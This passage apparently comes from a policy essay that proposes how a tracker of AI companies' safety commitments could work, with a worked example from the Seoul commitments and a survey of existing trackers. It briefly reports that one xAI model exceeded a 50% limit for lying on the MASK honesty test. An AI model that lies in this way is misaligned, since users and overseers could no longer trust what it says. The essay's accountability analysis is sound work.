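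AI safety groups have less experience of this work than animal groups. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has mostly sought influence from inside companies and governments. It also reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat, which PauseAI and the group Stop AI both condemned. Companies can also hit back at their critics, as OpenAI did when it subpoenaed the Midas Project and other non-profits. Johnston discusses that dispute in Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. Answering a subpoena takes a far larger share of a small group's time than of OpenAI's.

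*Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that campaigners can easily push companies to look better instead of being better. For example, an AI company could avoid accusations of breaking its own rules by making them vaguer.

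## How a tracker of AI safety commitments could work

A tracker of AI safety commitments could work in eight steps. Trackers of egg, deforestation and AI pledges already use most of these steps in some form. The last column of the table marks new proposals, which are so far supported only by argument.

| Step | Earlier case that supports it | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the exact text with its date | Campaigners could prove that Kraft Heinz shrank its egg pledge because they had the original | – |
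| 2. Split the text into single obligations | The 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the White House commitments | – |
| 3. Give each obligation a trigger | Egg pledges grouped by deadline year | Counting every model release as a new obligation |
| 4. Sort obligations by who can check them | Satellites can see soy fields but can't follow calves between farms | The whole step |
| 5. Grade the evidence | Forest 500's extra points for verified claims | One scale from company statement to measured result |
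| 6. Record every change of wording | The comparison of policy versions in *Silent Revision* | – |
| 7. Let the company reply before publication | Forest 500's objection period | – |
| 8. Assign a status and calculate rates | Forest Trends' separate count of dormant pledges | The five statuses and the range |

### Recording the promise

The tracker starts by saving a dated copy of the promise. In early 2025 Anthropic removed its White House commitments from its website, according to the Midas Project. A saved copy would show exactly what was removed. People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour the commitments. Without his reply, a tracker might have wrongly recorded them as abandoned.

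A tracker could use software to save most of the companies' documents. Open Terms Archive, a public record of companies' terms and policies, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Those documents cover how companies regulate the use of their products, but the same method would work for safety frameworks.

A person still has to look for new documents. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Anyone watching only the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed the policy that California can enforce. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

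Next, the tracker splits the text into separate obligations. The second paragraph of the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, asks companies to set risk thresholds, check whether their models have breached them, monitor how close the models are to breaching them, seek outside input, explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk. If the tracker treated the paragraph as one promise, a company that did five of these six things would get either full credit or none. But splitting gives the paragraph six times the weight in any rate the tracker calculates, so the tracker should publish its list of obligations before it scores anyone. It should also copy any escape clause into the entry, such as "as appropriate", which appears four times in the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text.

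Each obligation also needs a trigger, the event that makes it due. The trigger can be a date, such as that of the Paris summit, a model release, or a model crossing a threshold. Each new release gets its own entry, so the tracker shows a failure even if the company met the same obligation for an earlier model.

Thresholds are the hardest triggers to track because the company runs the tests and announces the result. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Still, a tracker shouldn't wait for companies to announce that they have crossed a threshold. It can also log near misses, such as Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that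 its models had reached one of its thresholds.

### Weighing the evidence

Before looking at any evidence, the tracker sorts the obligations into three groups: those that anyone can check, such as publishing a framework by the Seoul deadline; those that require inside access to check, such as testing a model before release; and those that nobody can check as written, such as "empowering" a safety team.

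Sorting pledges first, by whether they require publication, helps the tracker interpret a company's silence. If a company promised to publish something and hasn't, it has broken the promise, but if it promised to guard its model weights and has published nothing about them, outsiders don't know whether it kept the promise.

The evidence then gets a grade from 1 to 5:

1. The company says it kept the promise.
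2. The company publishes details that a critic could dispute, such as test results.
3. An outsider whom the company chose or paid confirms it.
4. An outsider whom the company neither chose nor paid confirms it.
5. Someone independent measures the result.

Grades 4 and 5 count as verification. Grade 3 should count only if the reviewer publishes what it checked and what it found, because otherwise the public has only the company's word that the review went well.

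The highest grade is sometimes possible because outsiders can run public tests on a released model. After releasing the coding model that exceeded its 50% limit for lying on the MASK test, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, according to Gallagher. That score is close enough to the limit to be worth checking.

When a company rewords a commitment, the tracker records both versions, the date, the company's reason and whether it announced the change. An unannounced change can itself break a promise, because the Seoul signers agreed to explain changes in their approach "through public updates".

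The tracker should show each company its entry before publishing it. Climate Action 100+, an investor group that assesses large polluters, describes a similar step in its *Company Review and Redress Process*. Researchers at the London School of Economics share preliminary assessments with the companies, which can respond with publicly available evidence. In 2026 the companies had about a month to respond. A month is too long for an AI model already in public use, and a week would be more sensible. The tracker should print the company's reply beside the entry whether or not it changes the result.

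### Five statuses and three rates

Every obligation has one of five statuses:

- **Verified kept:** independent evidence shows that the company did it.
- **Claimed kept:** the company says it did, and nobody independent has confirmed this.
- **Shown broken:** public evidence, which may be the company's own admission, shows that it didn't.
- **Silent:** the obligation has fallen due, and neither the company nor anyone else has published evidence either way.
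- **Not yet due:** the trigger hasn't happened.

The tracker excludes obligations that are not yet due and publishes three rates for the rest. In an invented example, a company has 12 obligations due, of which 5 are verified, 4 claimed, 1 broken and 2 silent.

| Rate | Formula | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | (verified + claimed) / due | (5 + 4) / 12 | 75% |
| Verified rate | verified / due | 5 / 12 | 42% |
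| Highest possible rate | (due − broken) / due | (12 − 1) / 12 | 92% |

If the statuses are right, the company has met between 42% and 92% of its obligations. The range is wide because the company has either claimed to meet the other six or said nothing about them, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

The reported rate doesn't show this. A second company with 9 verified obligations and 3 broken ones would also have a reported rate of 75%, but its other two rates would be 75% too, so outsiders would know exactly what share of its obligations it had kept. A third company with 9 claims and 3 silences would have the same reported rate, but its range would run from 0% to 100%.

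The range also gives companies a reason to accept outside checks, because each confirmed claim raises the lower figure. If the tracker gave only the reported rate, confirmation would not raise a company's figure, since unconfirmed claims already count in full.

The tracker should keep scoring deleted promises against their original wording and mark them as withdrawn. Otherwise, if the first company deleted its broken promise and the two it has been silent about, its reported rate would rise from 75% to 100% and its range would become 56% to 100%. The tracker could publish the rates with and without withdrawn promises, so that a company with a good reason for withdrawing one can make its case.

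None of these rates accounts for importance. A promise to halt a dangerous model counts as much as a promise to publish a blog post. Weighting the promises would fix this but add another judgement for people to dispute. Listing the few most serious promises individually above the rates is simpler. The tracker should also show the counts behind each rate, because with 12 obligations a single change moves a rate by about eight percentage points.

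### One Seoul obligation from start to finish

In the first paragraph of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system". A tracker would check this promise against releases such as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025.

AGORA's copy of the text dates from 22 September 2024. The UK government later added signers to the official page, so the tracker needs copies from before and after that change. Google is on both lists of signers.

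**Obligation.** Companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it, with no escape clause. The same paragraph also includes commitments to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" and to consider outside tests, which the tracker would list as separate entries.

Deploying a frontier model triggers the company's duty. If the tracker adopts the British parliamentarians' definition of deployment, Google's "experimental" label doesn't affect whether this model counts as deployed. Google told its critics that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments, so it seems to accept that they cover the model.

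**Who can check.** Only people with inside access can, because the testing happens before release.

Google published no model card on the day of the release, so the entry would start as "silent" unless the company had discussed its tests elsewhere. Nine days later, a Google executive said the company had already run the tests. The entry would then change to "claimed kept", with grade 1 evidence. Google published the model card on day 22 and a longer document on day 34, which would raise the grade to 2.

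In August, Google named some of its outside testers. The names help a tracker only if one of those testers confirms that it examined the model before the release on 25 March. The UK AI Security Institute can't confirm this, because Google gave the institute the model after the release.

**Changes of wording.** The addition of new signers goes into the log but doesn't alter Google's duty.

The tracker's staff would ask Google when it finished the assessment and who outside the company can confirm the date. This is more useful than asking whether Google kept its promise, because Google has already answered that question.

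The entry's status stays at "claimed kept". When xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, its status for the same obligation would have been "silent", unless xAI had described its tests somewhere else. Neither company has demonstrably broken the promise, since a missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests. The two releases together give a reported rate of 50%, a verified rate of 0% and a highest possible rate of 100%. The public record therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the two companies kept one of the most basic promises they made in Seoul.

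### Who could run it

| Who runs it | Independence | Access | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | Free of company money, but want a particular outcome | Public documents and leaks | Depends on donors; vulnerable to legal pressure |
| Academics | Good, unless companies fund the work | Mostly public documents | Projects end when their funding does |
| State institute | Free of company money, but often needs companies' goodwill | Can test models before release | Depends on the government of the day |
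| Industry body | Weak, because the members pay for it | Potentially the best | Lasts as long as the members want it |

Campaigners have the most reason to keep monitoring companies' pledges. The Midas Project doesn't accept direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors, or money from those companies' leaders. This protects it from financial pressure, but not from legal pressure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI subpoenaed all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. After the subpoena, every insurer that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, approached for legal cover turned him down. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he says in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

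OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest. Johnston replied that his group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, Futurism reported. A new tracker should buy insurance before it publishes any accusations, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

Academics are less likely to be accused of wanting companies to fail, but their projects often end early. In September 2023 a law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, began an archive of AI companies' terms that grew to 141 documents from 48 services. Volunteers took over when the research project finished. The tracking stopped on 1 December 2025, according to Open Terms Archive.

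Some projects have lasted longer, such as Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a study of its 2018 index. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use in different ways.

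A state institute can see what campaigners and academics can't, but it may hesitate to say that a company has broken a promise if that company can refuse to hand over its next model. Prosecutors in Pará can name slaughterhouses more freely because they have legal power over them. An industry body has plenty of inside knowledge but little reason to embarrass its members. The Frontier Model Forum already publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet their commitments, which is useful but different from checking whether they did.

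The work should probably be split between two organizations. A non-profit or university group, funded by several donors with no stake in AI companies, would keep the archive, assign the statuses and publish the rates. A state institute or an auditor would check the promises that can only be verified with access to the company, and would supply short confirmations such as "the company finished its tests before the release". These confirmations reveal no secrets and would move many entries from claimed to verified. Campaigners would use the results but have no say in them. Companies would still have to grant access, so until a law requires it, the verified rate may stay low for a long time.

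### Trackers that already exist

Several AI trackers already do parts of this work. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a scorecard of what AI companies were doing about safety and what they should do. Stein-Perlman described the site as unfunded, unincorporated and "just me". In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one made from scratch. He also launched a sister site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He wrote on AI Lab Watch that, as far as he knew, it was more or less the only analysis of those tests.

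The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard comes closest to the record of wording changes in step 6. It lists changes to the major companies' safety policies along with apparent violations.

| Tracker | What it covers | Who runs it | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety practices | One person, unfunded at launch | Rebuilt in May 2025 |
| AI Safety Claims Analysis | Companies' tests for dangerous capabilities | The same person | Launched in beta form in May 2025 |
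| Watchtower | Policy changes and violations | The Midas Project, a non-profit | Covered new cases in 2026 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The sixteen original Seoul signers | The Midas Project | Results announced in February 2025 |
| *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Twelve safety frameworks | METR, a research organisation | Edition of December 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Nine companies in six areas | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Edition of July 2026 |
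| White House study | Sixteen companies, 30 indicators | University researchers | One-off, with evidence up to December 2024 |
| Generative AI collection (EU) | 56 documents from 12 services | Open Terms Archive | Checks twice a day |
| Generative AI collection (volunteers) | 141 documents from 48 services | Open Terms Archive volunteers | Stopped in December 2025 |

Only the volunteer collection has clearly shut down, but others have fallen behind. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison, which was still current in November 2026, lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. By then Anthropic had rewritten the policy and dropped its promise to pause, so a reader who relied on METR's page would have believed that the promise still stood.

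None of these trackers appears to publish separate rates for promises that companies say they kept and promises that someone else has verified. Instead of building another scorecard, a new project could start with the evidence that the Midas Project and METR already collect and label each kept promise as company-reported or independently verified.

### Objections

A tracker might reward vague promises, because a company that promises very little can keep all of its promises. Gallagher makes this point about audits. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass. She wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. In American accounting, a non-profit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

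A tracker has no such authority, but it can penalize vague promises. It could be stricter than the White House study by never marking a promise as verified if nobody can check it as written. If 4 of a company's 12 promises were uncheckable, its verified rate could then be at most 67%.

To also account for promises that a company never makes, the tracker could use the Seoul text as a common list and show how many of the text's obligations each company has written into its own framework. METR's table of common elements already works in a similar way.

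A harder objection to answer is that companies can substitute documents for safety. A company could keep every promise on the list and still release a dangerous model, because the promises may be the wrong ones or the tests may miss the danger. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company changes nothing. A tracker that puts a high score at the top of its page could add to that illusion. It should describe its results as a record of promises, put the verified rate first and never give a company an overall grade for safety. Some readers will still treat the rate as a safety grade, just as readers misread Forest 500's results.

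Graders will also disagree. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" on his own site and saw it mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and that more conservative alternatives wouldn't.

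The three rates are easy to interpret because each is a share of obligations that have fallen due. But people can still disagree about a status, as the White House study's scorers often did at first, largely because of vague wording. The tracker can reduce disagreement by writing down what would count as success before the trigger happens. Where two graders still disagree, it can publish both answers, which is more honest than taking a vote. If one of the five verified promises in the invented example were in dispute, the tracker would report the verified rate as "33% or 42%".

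Small trackers may also struggle to keep pace with releases. They can respond quickly to a single case, but covering every company takes longer. By 10 February 2026, less than ten days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) had reported the Midas Project's complaint about it. If twelve companies each released four models a year and every release triggered five obligations, the tracker would need 240 entries a year. That is half the number of scores in the White House study, which four researchers produced, so a small paid team could manage it, but one unpaid person probably couldn't for long.

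AI tools can help search for evidence, as one did in the White House study, but a person should still read every document, especially if the company under review made the tool.
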